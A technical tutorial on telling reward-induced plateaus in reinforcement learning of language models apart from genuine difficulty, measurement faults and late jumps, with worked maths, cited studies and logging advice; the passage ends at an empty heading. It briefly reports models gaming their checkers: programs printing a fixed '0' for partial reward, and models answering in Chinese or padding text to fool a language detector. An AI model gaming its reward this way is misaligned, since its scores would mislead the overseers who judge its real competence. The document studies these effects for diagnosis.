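# Diagnosing partial-credit plateaus from training curves and rollout statistics

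## What a partial-credit plateau is and what else looks like one

Reinforcement learning trains a language model on its own attempts. The model answers a problem several times, a scoring program gives each answer a number called the reward, and an update to the model's parameters makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. Developers use it mostly where a program can check the result, as with math problems that have a known answer or code that comes with tests. If only correct answers are rewarded, the model can't learn from problems it never solves. Many developers therefore also reward partial success, for instance based on the share of tests that a program passes.

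Partial credit usually gets the score rising at first. In a partial-credit plateau, the score then levels off because of a fault in the reward, while complete solutions stay rare or absent. The same pattern can appear when the problem is too hard for the model, so someone has to determine which is the cause.

### How a group of scored attempts trains a model

Researchers call the model under training the *policy* because they treat it as a probability distribution over answers to a problem. A *rollout* is one attempt sampled from that distribution, from the prompt until the policy stops or a limit cuts it off. Group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a widely used algorithm for this kind of training, samples a *group* of rollouts for the same problem and scores them against each other. In *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*, Li, Liu and colleagues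 (2026) drew 64 problems per training step and 16 rollouts for each.

*Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (Verma, 2026), a practitioner's account of runs on one or a few GPUs, describes a single training step. The trainer draws a batch of problems, the policy writes a group of rollouts for each, and the reward function scores them. The trainer turns the scores into advantages, uses these to compute the gradient (the direction in which to move the parameters), and takes a small step in that direction. The updated policy then writes the next batch of rollouts.

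A rollout's *advantage* measures how much better it did than the rest of its group. If the group's rewards have mean μ and standard deviation σ, the advantage of rollout i, with reward rᵢ, is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − μ) / σ

Implementations add a tiny constant to σ to avoid dividing by zero. The gradient is essentially a sum over the group of each rollout's advantage times the direction that would make that rollout more probable. A positive advantage raises a rollout's probability, a negative one lowers it, and an advantage of zero contributes nothing to the gradient.

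If a group of four rollouts has rewards 1, 0, 0 and 0, the mean is 0.25 and σ is about 0.43, so the success gets an advantage of about +1.73 and each failure about −0.58. If all four fail, every reward equals the mean of 0, so all four advantages are 0. The advantages are also 0 if all four succeed or all four score 0.6. A group with identical scores therefore doesn't change the parameters unless the training objective contains another term, such as a penalty for drifting from the original model.

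On hard problems, most groups are silent in this way. If the policy solves a problem with probability p, and each rollout earns a reward of 1 or 0, then all G rollouts in a group get the same reward with probability p^G + (1 − p)^G. *Thompson-Sampled Curriculum for GRPO* (2026) uses this formula to explain wasted computation. With 16 rollouts per group, about 85% of groups are silent when p is 0.01, 98% when p is 0.001, and all of them when p is 0. For this reason, the reward in Verma's first serious run stayed at exactly 0.000 for 156 steps.

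### Two ways to pay for a program

Suppose a programming problem comes with K tests, and let sₖ be 1 if a program passes test k and 0 if it fails. The program's pass rate is r = (s₁ + … + s_K) / K. A *binary reward* pays 1 when r = 1 and 0 for everything else. A *partial-credit reward*, also called a dense reward, is any graded score that pays for part of a solution, and the usual choice for code is r itself. Here is what the two make of the same four rollouts when K = 10:

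| Rollout | Tests passed | Binary reward | Advantage | Partial-credit reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.94 |
| B | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0.6 | +0.94 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.3 | −0.47 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.1 | −1.41 |

This group provides no learning signal under the binary reward. With the pass rate as the reward, the policy moves towards A and B and away from D. This is the argument for partial credit on problems where no rollout succeeds, and scores also spread out in real training. In one run that Li and colleagues analysed, 77.5% of the groups whose scores were not all the same contained three or more different scores, and 47.2% of the rollouts in those groups had a pass rate strictly between 0 and 1.

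The danger is that the arithmetic in the same table doesn't depend on how close A or B is to a program that passes all ten tests, and Li and colleagues found the pass rate to be an unreliable guide to that. If the policy ends up writing only programs that pass six tests, the scores agree again, at 0.6, and training on the problem stops before the problem is solved. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026) prove in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that, for a simplified policy, answers with middling reward can hold up training for arbitrarily long even when the scores don't all agree.

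Anyone who trains on partial credit needs to track the *full-solve rate* as well as the mean reward. The full-solve rate is the share of rollouts that are full solutions, regardless of the reward used in training. It equals the mean reward when the reward is binary, but with partial credit the mean reward can climb for a long time while the full-solve rate stays at zero.

### A claim about a run that may not exist

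A *partial-credit plateau* is a state in which the policy has settled on partial solutions, although a different reward would have led it to full ones with the same model, data and compute. Training logs can show that the policy has settled on partial solutions, but any evidence from inside the run about what a different reward would have done is circumstantial. For example, a mean reward that flattens at 0.6 with no full solutions is compatible with a plateau, but also with several other explanations. Only a second run with a different reward can give direct evidence.

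*Agnostics* (2025), a project on training models to write code in less common programming languages, includes a small comparison of this kind. The developers trained Qwen 3 4B, a four-billion-parameter model, on competitive-programming problems in Lua. In two runs, a program received a reward of 0.2 if it ran without an error but printed a wrong answer, and 1 if it passed every test. Those two models fully solved 13.33% and 15.62% of the held-out problems on the first try, while the model trained without the 0.2 reward solved 24.76%. During training, reward from partial credit rose faster than reward from full solutions, and some of the programs the developers inspected ignored the problem and printed a fixed string such as "0".

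The gap supports the counterfactual, since the same model solved more of the same problems in full under the other reward, but the evidence is limited. The held-out set has only 105 problems. On a second benchmark, the partial-credit models scored 18.57 and 20.16 against 23.00, but two repeat runs with the ordinary reward scored 19.87 and 21.58, so the difference may be mostly run-to-run noise. The partial-credit models also continued to solve some problems in full, so "settled" is a matter of degree, and a plateau can limit the full-solve rate without keeping it at zero.

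### Other reasons for a flat full-solve rate

**Genuine difficulty** means that the model does not reach full solutions under any reward tried, with the data and compute available. A practitioner who believes this is the cause keeps the reward unchanged and typically adds easier problems or moves to a stronger model.

Whether a task is genuinely too difficult for a model depends partly on the training data, and better data can make it learnable. *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?* (Prakash and Buvanesh, 2025) describes an experiment in which a 1.5-billion-parameter model had to find a path through a star-shaped graph with ten branches of ten nodes each. The model never succeeded before training, and training it on a binary reward failed. Three methods designed for sparse rewards also failed, including two that score intermediate steps. Those scores depend on whether continuations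 from a step ever succeed, and since none did, the scores were zero too. Using stronger models to generate the continuations produced non-zero scores about half the time, but the policy still did not learn the task. When Prakash and Buvanesh mixed in an equal share of smaller graphs, with five branches of five nodes each, the same model learned to solve the large ones from the binary reward.

Someone who mistakes a plateau for difficulty may pay for a larger model when changing the reward would have been enough, and someone who makes the opposite mistake can spend weeks adjusting rewards for a problem that the model cannot learn from that data. Verma faced this question when training a 14-billion-parameter model to repair real software bugs. By step 146 the mean reward was about 0.18, slightly below its level at step 16, and only about 5% of rollouts passed any test. The run gave partial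 rewards for things such as the length of the output and the number of commands run. Verma lists both these misdirected rewards and the model's limited capacity among the causes, and recommends replacing this kind of reward with training on a stronger model's guidance. Verma may well be right, but successive runs in the series changed other settings along with the reward, so comparing them cannot separate the effects of the two causes.

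**A run that has yet to make a late jump** shows the same flat line as a true plateau. A *late jump*, which some papers call grokking, is a sudden rise in the full-solve rate after a long flat stretch. If one is coming, the right response is to keep training. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) reports a run that stayed below 1% full solutions for about 450 steps before it climbed to nearly 100%. Waiting on a true plateau only wastes compute, but stopping too early can destroy a good run. Verma had drafted the order to stop a 32-billion-parameter run because about 70% of its steps logged zero reward and zero loss. Every rollout in those steps had failed, but the mean reward on the remaining steps was 0.48, and the model was learning steadily.

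In a **measurement fault**, the model produces full solutions, or could, but the scoring program doesn't mark them correct. The cause may be a broken test or an error in the answer extractor, the code that picks the final answer out of the model's text. The practitioner should stop training, repair the scoring program and rescore the saved rollouts.

If one of ten tests is broken and rejects every correct program, a perfect solution scores 0.9 and never gets full credit. Under partial credit, the policy may converge on perfect solutions, and its curves will look just like a plateau at 0.9. Switching to a binary reward, the natural remedy for a plateau, would make things worse because no rollout could earn any reward. Answer extractors can fail in a similar way. In one of Verma's evaluations, the model's reasoning used up the 512-token limit before it reached an answer, so the extractor took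 an intermediate number instead and the model looked broken. With a higher limit, reasoning mode off and a strict extractor, the model scored 90.5%.

Faults of this sort are too common to rule out without checking. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* (February 2026) describes an audit of 27.6% of that benchmark of software bugs, drawn from problems that models often failed. At least 59.4% of the audited problems had tests that reject working solutions. Training data has the same fault. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) reports that 55% of the tasks judged in SWE-Gym, a collection of bug-fixing tasks, have a test that rejects correct fixes. Models trained on audited tasks scored 2.4 and 2.7 points higher on two held-out benchmarks than models trained on the originals. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) repaired or removed 480 of 731 tasks, though that count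 includes defects with the opposite effect, such as instructions that give the solution away.

An audit can also rule out a faulty checker. *ProbeAgent* (2026) ran the *reference solution*, a known full solution kept for measurement, in nine test environments that every agent had failed. All nine accepted it, so the failures were real, and the remaining possible explanations are difficulty, a plateau or too little training.

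A faulty checker can even produce what looks like a late jump. In an experiment from *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (2026), the checker rejected every answer written in English. Training stalled until the models found a way around the fault, and then performance rose. One model learned to answer in Chinese, and another inserted repetitive English words that confused the language detector. If a checker rejects everything from some domain and there is no way around the fault, training on that domain will stay flat.

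### What to record from the start

Telling these states apart takes data that many training set-ups average away. The minimum is one record per rollout:

| Field | Use |
|---|---|
| Problem | Together with the checkpoint, identifies the group |
| Checkpoint (the saved copy of the policy, or the training step, that produced the rollout) | Puts rollouts in order of training |
| Each reward component, separately | Separates income from partial and from full solutions |
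| Full-solve flag | Gives the full-solve rate under any reward |
| Tests passed, one by one | Exposes a single test that no rollout ever passes |
| Length, in tokens or turns | Shows attempts growing or shrinking |
| Reason for stopping | Separates rollouts that the policy ended itself from cases of *truncation*, where a limit on tokens, turns or time cut the rollout off |

Verma recommends watching five figures per batch: the mean reward, its spread, the share of groups with identical scores, the share in which all rollouts fail, and the share in which all succeed. All five can be computed from these records. Under partial credit, the last two need the full-solve flag, since every rollout in a group can score 0.6 without fully solving the problem. It also helps to keep the text of at least a sample of rollouts. In *Agnostics*, reading the rollouts revealed the programs that only print "0".

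## How training comes to settle on partial solutions

Training can settle on a partial solution even though a full solution earns the highest reward with or without partial credit. This happens because a policy learns most from the answers it already writes often. A common partial solution can gain probability so much faster than a rare full solution that the full solution becomes even rarer. Shang and colleagues worked out how this happens in a setting simple enough for exact calculation.

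### Probability times advantage

Their policy chooses from a fixed list of answers to a single problem. Each answer y has a number θ(y), called its logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

π(y) = exp(θ(y)) / Σ_z exp(θ(z))

The sum runs over all answers, so raising one logit takes probability away from every other answer. In the basic version of the model, training moves each logit at a speed equal to the answer's probability times its advantage:

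dθ(y)/dt = π(y) · A(y), with A(y) = r(y) − V

Here r(y) is the answer's reward and V is the policy's mean reward. This version of the advantage leaves out GRPO's division by the standard deviation. Time t is continuous, as if training took many tiny steps. Shang and colleagues used a learning rate of 0.1 in their small simulations, so one unit of time there corresponds to ten updates.

The factor π(y) reflects the fact that a policy gets feedback on an answer only as often as it writes it. A modest advantage on a common answer can therefore move its logit faster than a large advantage on a rare one. An answer can even lose probability while its logit rises, if the other logits rise faster on average:

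d ln π(y)/dt = π(y)A(y) − Σ_z π(z) · π(z)A(z)

The last term is the average speed of all the logits, weighted by probability.

### An example with 102 answers

Suppose a problem has one full solution, which the policy writes 1% of the time, and one partial solution, which it writes 30% of the time. The remaining 69% is spread evenly over 100 bad answers. With partial credit, the rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0, and the mean reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.30 × 0.5 = 0.16. With a binary reward, the mean is 0.01. The logits start to move at these speeds:

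| Answer | Probability | Advantage, partial credit | Logit speed, partial credit | Advantage, binary | Logit speed, binary |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full solution | 0.01 | +0.84 | +0.0084 | +0.99 | +0.0099 |
| Partial solution | 0.30 | +0.34 | +0.1020 | −0.01 | −0.0030 |
| Each bad answer | 0.0069 | −0.16 | −0.0011 | −0.01 | −0.00007 |

The log-probability of a response changes at the speed of its logit minus the probability-weighted average speed of all the logits. Under partial credit, that average is 0.01 × 0.0084 + 0.30 × 0.1020 − 0.69 × 0.0011, or about 0.0299. The full solution's logit rises at only 0.0084, so its log-probability falls by 0.0215 per unit of time. Under the binary reward, the average is −0.0008 and the full solution's logit rises at 0.0099, so its log-probability rises by about 0.011 per unit of time.

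Solving the equations numerically shows where the two runs go from there:

| Time | Partial solution, partial credit | Full solution, partial credit | Mean reward, partial credit | Full solution, binary reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30% | 1.0% | 0.16 | 1.0% |
| 10 | 58% | 0.65% | 0.30 | 1.1% |
| 30 | 88% | 0.20% | 0.44 | 1.5% |
| 100 | 97% | 0.04% | 0.49 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 99.8% | 0.004% | 0.50 | 99.9% |

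This is a small example of a partial-credit plateau. At time 30, someone comparing mean rewards would prefer the partial-credit run, 0.44 to 0.015. By time 100, that run has almost stopped improving, and the other will soon solve the problem most of the time.

The partial solution keeps gaining probability as long as bad answers are more common than full solutions, because the mean reward then stays below 0.5 and the partial solution scores above average. In this example, its advantage always equals half the difference between the total probability of the bad answers and that of the full solution. Mei and Osband (2026), in *Delightful Gradients Accelerate Corner Escape*, call this self-trapping. In their example, with three answers worth 1, 0.9 and 0.1 and starting probabilities of 0.01, 0.05 and 0.94, ordinary training first moved towards the second-best answer and took over 7,000 iterations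 to get away from it. A modified update that suppresses the contribution of worse-than-average answers escaped much faster, which supports their account of the cause.

In the 102-answer example, the escape takes far longer. The bad answers and the full solution lose probability at nearly the same proportional rate, so the ratio between them hardly changes. According to the equations, the full solution doesn't begin to recover until after time 10¹⁹.

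Real training differs from these equations in two ways, with opposite effects. First, GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which gives rare successes more weight. In a group with 15 partial solutions scoring 0.5 and one full solution scoring 1, the full solution gets an advantage of +3.87 and each partial solution gets −0.26. Second, the policy can learn from a full solution only if it samples one. At the start of the example, about 15% of groups of 16 contain a full solution. By time 100, only 0.7% do, while about a third contain a bad answer and so may still push the policy towards the partial solution.

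### What the theorem covers

Shang and colleagues prove a general version of this. They compare two runs from the same starting policy. In the first, a mediocre answer receives an intermediate reward, and in the second it receives the same low reward as the bad answers. If the best answer starts with probability p₀, the first run takes at least a constant times p₀^(−14/13) to get close to the maximum reward, while the second takes at most another constant times 1/p₀. The difference between the two times grows without limit as p₀ approaches zero.

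The proof assumes a single prompt, exact gradients instead of sampled rollouts, infinitesimally small steps, and orthonormal features. Each answer has a feature vector, a list of numbers that determines how the shared parameters affect its logit. These vectors are *orthonormal* when each has length one and is at right angles to the others. An update that favours one answer then has no direct effect on any other logit.

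The theorem also sets conditions on the starting policy, which the 102-answer example doesn't meet. With the example's rewards, a full solution would have to start with a probability below about 8 in a million, and bad answers with a combined probability of at most 0.05. So the example illustrates the mechanism, but the theorem doesn't guarantee its outcome. The simulations by Shang and colleagues also fall outside these conditions, since the best answer starts at 5% to 15%. Training still stalled in them, and for longer when the best answer started out rarer. The same thing happened when they trained on sampled answers.

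The guaranteed delay is modest at realistic probabilities. For p₀ of one in a million, p₀^(−14/13) is only about three times 1/p₀, before the constants. This is a lower bound, and actual delays can be much longer. The policy does eventually reach the best answer in this setting, but that may take far longer than any training budget allows.

### When partial and full solutions have something in common

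The assumption about features is the most likely to fail in practice. A program that is correct except for one edge case shares most of its code with a full solution, so making that program more likely should often make the full solution more likely too. But a program that prints "0" for every input, like those in *Agnostics*, shares almost no code with a full solution.

When the features aren't orthonormal, a push on one answer also moves the logits of other answers, in proportion to the inner product of the two feature vectors. This product is positive when the answers have similar features, so that raising one logit raises the other, and negative when raising one lowers the other. In the example, suppose that all the vectors have length one, that the full and partial solutions have inner product ρ, and that each bad answer's vector is orthogonal to all the others. The full solution's log-probability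 then starts to change at a rate of about −0.0215 + 0.0985ρ under partial credit and 0.0107 − 0.0059ρ under the binary reward. Under partial credit, it initially rises if ρ is above 0.22, and rises faster than under the binary reward if ρ is above 0.31. At ρ = 0.5, the rates are +0.028 under partial credit and +0.008 under the binary reward.

Shang and colleagues prove that, over a whole run, a negative inner product between the two feature vectors lengthens the delay, and that for some starting policies the full solution never takes over, even though the parameters could represent a policy that almost always writes it. They also prove that when the inner product is positive and the vectors have suitable lengths, partial credit doesn't cause the stall. If the overlap is strong enough, training fails under the reward without partial credit instead, because punishing the partial solution also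 suppresses the full one.

Nobody can read ρ off a training log. Whether a partial solution can lead to a full one depends on how the model represents it, and that can differ completely between two programs that pass the same number of tests.

### Evidence from language models

Two recent works suggest that "probability times advantage" describes how broad kinds of behaviour change in training, even in a language model with billions of shared parameters and an astronomical number of possible answers. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) models the change in a behaviour's log-weight in each batch as a constant times its share of rollouts times its mean advantage. It fits the constant to a single run, reuses it for others, and compares predicted with realised reward gains across 318 post-training runs. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, derived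 a related equation, known in evolutionary biology as the Price equation, and found that it closely tracked how traits changed in models trained with GRPO. Both works study traits such as misbehaviour, so they support the rule in general but provide little evidence about partial solutions.

The most direct evidence on partial solutions is an experiment by Shang and colleagues with Qwen3-1.7B, a small open-weight model. They took 4,000 ordinary prompts and added the same pair of constraints to each. The constraints came from IFBench, a benchmark of instructions that a program can check. One pair required the response to start with a verb and each word to begin with the next letter of the alphabet. Another pair required exactly 13 numbers and a new line for every word. They trained the model with GRPO for 1,000 steps, with 96 rollouts per prompt. The partial-credit reward gave 0.5 for each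 constraint that a response met, and the binary reward gave 1 only for meeting both.

When the model started out much better at one constraint than the other, partial credit could lead it to learn only the easier one, while the binary reward could teach it both. When the model met the two constraints about equally often at the start, both rewards tended to work. Shang and colleagues saw the same pattern in Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and OLMo-2-1B-Instruct, with different constraints.

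However, the binary reward was unreliable. In the setting where it beat partial credit, the model learned both constraints in only about half of the runs and neither in the rest, apparently because success depended on sampling enough full solutions early on. One failed run with a binary reward therefore doesn't show that the task is too hard.

The appendix has exceptions to the main pattern. In one pair, the model had to use every standard punctuation mark and at least seven names from a list. In another, it had to start with a verb and count from 10 to 50, printing only multiples of 7. In each pair, one constraint was much easier than the other at the start, yet the model quickly learned both under partial credit. With the binary reward, it learned both constraints in one pair but failed on the other pair. A gap in starting difficulty is therefore at most a warning sign of a plateau. Shang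 and colleagues chose the reported pairs to represent the behaviours they saw, so the experiment doesn't measure how common plateaus are.

Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on a single problem from the AIME, a high-school math competition. The model solved it in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training with a binary reward, and 92.2% after training with partial credit for reaching five intermediate results. Each intermediate result was a real step towards the answer, and later steps earned much more reward than earlier ones.

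In a second task, the model had to reproduce a film quotation, and the partial-credit reward was higher the fewer edits its output needed to match the target. Qwen3-1.7B started with about 0.5% exact matches and reached nearly 50% with this reward, compared with 10% with the binary reward. But when Clay and colleagues first trained the model on the quotation, so that it started at 14%, the binary reward took it to 98.7% and the edit-distance reward did worse. They think this is probably because edit distance gives too little extra reward for an exact match over a near miss.

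### Why the right optimum is not enough

Some designers try to keep partial credit from changing which policy is best. In *Long-Horizon Language Model Reinforcement Learning via Progressive Point Matching*, for example, Fu, Frans and colleagues (2026) break a worked solution to each problem into intermediate results, which they call reasoning points, and reward each segment of a rollout for the new points it reaches. These rewards add up to the number of points reached by the end. If a rollout reaches the final answer by a different route, it gets credit for all the points it skipped, so a successful rollout always earns the maximum.

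Fu and colleagues prove that, if some policy reaches the final answer with probability 1, the best policies under this reward are exactly the best policies under a binary one. Under that condition, no policy can earn more by collecting intermediate results than by finishing. Training can still stall, because the proof identifies the best policies but doesn't show that training reaches them. In the 102-answer example, too, always writing the full solution is the best policy under both rewards, but one of the runs still gets stuck.

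The condition in the proof also matters because if the token limit is too short for any policy to finish, the best a policy can do is collect as many points as possible. Fu and colleagues suspect that intermediate limits cause a different problem. On very hard math problems, a policy trained with a limit of 8,000 tokens tended to guess an answer early and stop. A policy trained with a limit of 4,000 tokens never reached a final answer in training, but it did better than the first policy when both had 16,000 tokens at test time.

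The method still did well on synthetic math problems of medium length, where it brought Qwen3-1.7B to a success rate of 41.5%, compared with 8.4% for the binary reward. On the shortest problems it did slightly worse than the binary reward, with 65.2% against 68.4%. Intermediate results on the way to a solution are probably the kind of partial success that overlaps with full success. If so, that overlap explains the good results better than the theorem about optimal policies does.

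### An older account of plateaus

Researchers studied plateaus in reinforcement learning before they used it to train language models. *Ray Interference* (Schaul, Borsa and colleagues, 2019) traced some of them to two conditions that occur together. The task has several components that compete for the same parameters, so progress on one sets back another. The policy also generates its own training data, so it gets little to learn from on components it is bad at. Together, these conditions make the policy learn one component at a time, with a plateau before each new one.

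In the smallest example, a policy has to choose the right one of two actions in each of two situations. If J is its success rate in one situation, the learning signal for that situation scales with J(1 − J), which is close to zero both when the policy has mastered the situation and when it nearly always fails. In supervised learning, where the policy is shown the right action every time, the factor is 1 − J and the plateaus disappear. Unequal success rates at the start made a long plateau more likely, much as unequal constraints did for Qwen3-1.7B. With eight components, each plateau took exponentially longer to overcome than the one before.

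If the unit tests of a programming problem behave like these components, a policy could learn the easy tests and then plateau until it begins to learn a hard one. The curve would then jump late in training even though the reward function had not changed. Schaul and colleagues advise looking at individual runs, because averaging over many runs smooths out the plateaus.

### Predictions

The mechanism implies that the partial score should rise and then level off near the value of the favoured partial solution, while the full-solve rate stays low or falls. At the same time, answers should become less varied, and more groups should have identical scores above zero.

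Attempts at the whole problem should also become rarer if failed attempts score worse than a safe partial solution. Suppose a full attempt succeeds 1% of the time and otherwise passes 30% of the tests. Its average reward is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.3, or about 0.31, so training favors a partial solution that reliably earns 0.5. The result is a falling *attempt rate*, the share of rollouts that try to solve the whole problem, whether or not they succeed.

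Almost none of this requires the full solution to be within reach. If full attempts in that calculation never succeed, they earn 0.30 instead of 0.31, and the policy still abandons them. Clay and colleagues produced a case like this by first training a model away from the correct answer to the AIME problem. When they then trained it with partial credit, its mean reward climbed steadily to about 0.6, but it solved the problem in 0% of samples. Training with the binary reward also left it at 0%. Someone looking only at the reward curve would mistake the partial-credit run for a plateau.

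The most informative early sign is a fall in the full-solve rate from a level clearly above zero, since a model that could never solve the problem could not show this fall. Detecting it takes many samples. In the 102-answer example, 1,000 rollouts would contain about ten full solutions at the start and two at time 30.

| Signal | In a partial-credit plateau | Under genuine difficulty, with the same reward |
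|---|---|---|
| Partial score | Rises, then levels off below the maximum | The same |
| Full-solve rate | Stays low, or falls from a measurable starting level | Stays at or near zero, with little room to fall |
| Variety of answers | Shrinks towards a few partial solutions | Can shrink in the same way |
| Attempt rate | Falls if failed attempts earn less than the partial solution | Falls under the same condition |
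| Success of the remaining attempts | Sometimes above zero | At or near zero |
| Full-solve rate in new runs with a different reward | Rises in at least some runs | Stays at or near zero |

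## Comparing the partial score with the rate of full solutions

The easiest check on a partial-credit run is to calculate how much of the mean reward comes from full solutions. It requires no new rollouts, only the reward and full-solve flag logged for each existing one. If the full-solve rate is climbing, the policy hasn't converged on partial solutions and the run hasn't plateaued yet.

### Splitting the mean reward

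Suppose a batch has N rollouts and S of them are full solutions, which earn 1 each. If the other N − S rollouts earn m on average, the total reward is S + (N − S)m. Dividing by N, and writing s for the full-solve rate S/N, gives the mean reward:

R = s + (1 − s)m

This holds for any batch in which every full solution earns 1. If a length penalty or something similar reduces the average reward of full solutions to a, the first term becomes sa.

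The same rise in R can come from very different changes in the policy. Suppose the mean reward climbs from 0.40 to 0.60 and the full-solve rate starts at 2%:

| | Full-solve rate s | Mean score of the other rollouts m | Mean reward R |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.02 | 0.39 | 0.40 |
| End, if only the partial solutions got better | 0.02 | 0.59 | 0.60 |
| End, if only full solutions became more common | 0.35 | 0.39 | 0.60 |
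| End, if both changed | 0.10 | 0.56 | 0.60 |

When s and m both change, the rise in R can be split between them using s̄ and m̄, the averages of their start and end values. The rise is exactly (1 − m̄)Δs + (1 − s̄)Δm, where Δ is the change from start to end. In the last row, the first term, from more full solutions, is about 0.04 of the 0.20 rise, and the second, from better partial solutions, is about 0.16.

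The set of rollouts that m averages over changes during training. Suppose that five out of ten rollouts score 0.9 and five score 0.1, and that training then turns all the 0.9s into full solutions. The full-solve rate rises from 0 to 50%, but m drops from 0.5 to 0.1 because it no longer includes the rollouts that scored 0.9, and the mean reward only rises from 0.50 to 0.55. So a falling m is no cause for concern while s is rising, and the reward curve can stay almost flat during rapid learning.

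The mean reward R alone puts only loose limits on the full-solve rate s. If c is the most a rollout can earn without solving the problem, then m lies between 0 and c, and s lies between (R − c)/(1 − c) and R. With ten tests and the pass rate as the reward, c is 0.9. A mean reward of 0.60 is then compatible with any full-solve rate from 0 to 60%, and the lower limit rises above zero only when R exceeds 0.9.

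The limits are looser still when near misses can score almost 1. In *RLVR for code execution prediction*, a thread on the Hugging Face forum, a developer describes training Qwen3-4B to predict the exact output of a program, using several graded rewards combined. The reward per rollout reached values such as 0.972 and 0.984 while accuracy stuck at about 72%. If those values are averages, the wrong answers were earning 0.90 to 0.94. That would explain why the reward curve looked so good, but accuracy still didn't improve when the developer switched to rewarding only exact matches. This is one person's account of one project, and the model may have reached its limit.

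### When a rate of zero counts as flat

A full-solve rate that looks flat at zero may be too low to measure. If the true rate is s, then n independent rollouts all fail with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. Setting this probability to 5% and solving for s gives the highest rate still reasonably compatible with seeing no successes. For large n, this rate is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

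| Rollouts, all failed | Where such a number might come from | Upper limit on the full-solve rate |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | One group | 17% |
| 223 | One problem over a whole run | 1.3% |
| 768 | 48 problems, one group each | 0.39% |
| 76,800 | The same 48 problems at 100 training steps | 0.0039% |

The second row uses the training set-up of Li and colleagues, who trained on 3,521 problems for 768 steps. With 64 problems per step and 16 rollouts per problem, the policy attempted each problem about 223 times on average over the run. A problem it never solved could still have had a full-solve rate of 1%.

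Whether a limit is low enough depends on what the practitioner wants to rule out. At a rate of 0.39%, about 6% of groups of 16 would still contain a full solution, so a binary reward would occasionally provide a training signal. At 0.0039%, a run with 1,024 rollouts per step would produce about one full solution every 25 steps. Anyone who calls a rate flat should therefore report the limit as well as the observed rate of zero.

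A pooled limit applies to the average over the pooled problems and steps. One of the 48 problems could have a rate far above 0.39%, and the policy may be better at step 100 than at step 1. The limit also covers only those 48 problems. If they are a random sample from a set of thousands, the relevant sample size is 48, and the policy could regularly solve up to about 6% of the whole set.

When only a few rollouts succeed, the textbook error bar of 1.96 standard errors on either side is unreliable. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) shows that this bar shrinks to nothing as the observed rate approaches zero, which wrongly suggests certainty. It finds that the Wilson score interval and simple Bayesian intervals work well on small samples. For 2 successes in 768 rollouts, the textbook formula gives a range from −0.1% to 0.6%, while the Wilson interval runs from 0.07% to 0.94%. Six successes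 in the next 768 rollouts, a rate of 0.78%, would therefore not be clear evidence of a rise.

No number of failed rollouts can rule out a late jump, because they measure the policy as it is now.

### One split for each difficulty band

A full-solve rate averaged over the whole training set can hide problems that the model never fully solves. If half the problems are easy and their rate rises from 30% to 90% while the other half stay at zero, the overall rate triples from 15% to 45%.

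*POPE* (Qu, Setlur and colleagues, 2026) describes a stall of this kind in Qwen3-4B-Instruct, trained on 256 hard math problems mixed with 256 easier ones. Before training, the model almost never solved the hard problems, even with many attempts at each, and solved the easier ones about 30% of the time. During training, the reward on the easier problems rose. The share of hard problems solved at least once in several attempts rose quickly but soon levelled off, and ended lower than when the model trained on the hard problems alone. Mixing in problems with a starting success rate of 60% left even more of the hard ones unsolved.

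Qu and colleagues attribute the stall on hard problems to ray interference, the competition between tasks that Schaul and colleagues described. Qu's group used a binary reward throughout, so hard problems stalling while easy ones improve isn't evidence against partial credit in particular.

Easier problems can also help. In the graph task described earlier, Prakash and Buvanesh found that the model learned to solve the hardest graphs when they trained it on all the difficulties they had, so they didn't need to pick out the right one. The size of the gap between difficulty levels may matter. *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics* (2026) analyses training on a mixture of problems in which each level needs a fixed multiple of the reasoning steps of the level below. When the multiple is small, progress at one level carries over smoothly to the next, but when it is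 large, performance on the harder level stays flat for a long time and then jumps. A flat line in the hardest band is therefore more worrying if the model has long since mastered the band just below it than if it is still improving there.

The difficulty bands should come from the starting policy's success rates and stay fixed for the whole run. If "hard" means "not solved so far", the full-solve rate of the hard band is zero by definition. The split also has to include every rollout the policy sampled. Many training set-ups discard groups with identical scores before the update, so averages over the remaining groups omit problems where every rollout fails.

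Within a band, it helps to split the score further, by problem and then by test. The mean pass rate on a problem is the average of the pass rates of its individual tests, so gains on easy tests alone can raise it substantially. For example, suppose a problem has 20 tests, and the policy passes 18 of them 80% of the time each and never passes the other two. If training brings the 18 easy tests to 100%, the mean reward rises from 0.72 to 0.90 without any full solutions.

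Lopsided test suites like this are common. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary*, measured how often Qwen3-8B passed each test in TACO, a collection of programming problems. They counted a test as easy if more than 80% of the model's programs passed it. On 53% of the problems, over 90% of the tests were already easy before training. Tests of medium difficulty became easy during training. They propose giving more weight to tests that the current policy rarely passes and adding a binary reward for passing every test. Because those weights change as the policy improves, a practitioner who uses them should compute m from the unweighted pass rate so that values of m are comparable across steps.

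The full-solve rate can't exceed the pass rate of the hardest test, so if no rollout passes a particular test, the full-solve rate is zero. That test may be broken, in which case the reference solution will probably fail it too. If the test is sound, its pass rate is worth plotting separately, because it has to rise above zero before the full-solve rate can.

A rising m doesn't always mean that the policy is getting closer to a full solution, either. Li and colleagues had a language model, DeepSeek-R1, compare failed programs with a reference solution and sort them into those that a small fix might repair and those that took a wrong approach. In 36.5% of the 318 problems where a group contained both kinds, a program with a wrong approach outscored every repairable one. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before it ran out of time, while a program with the right idea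 but a logical error passed none.

### A written rule and its errors

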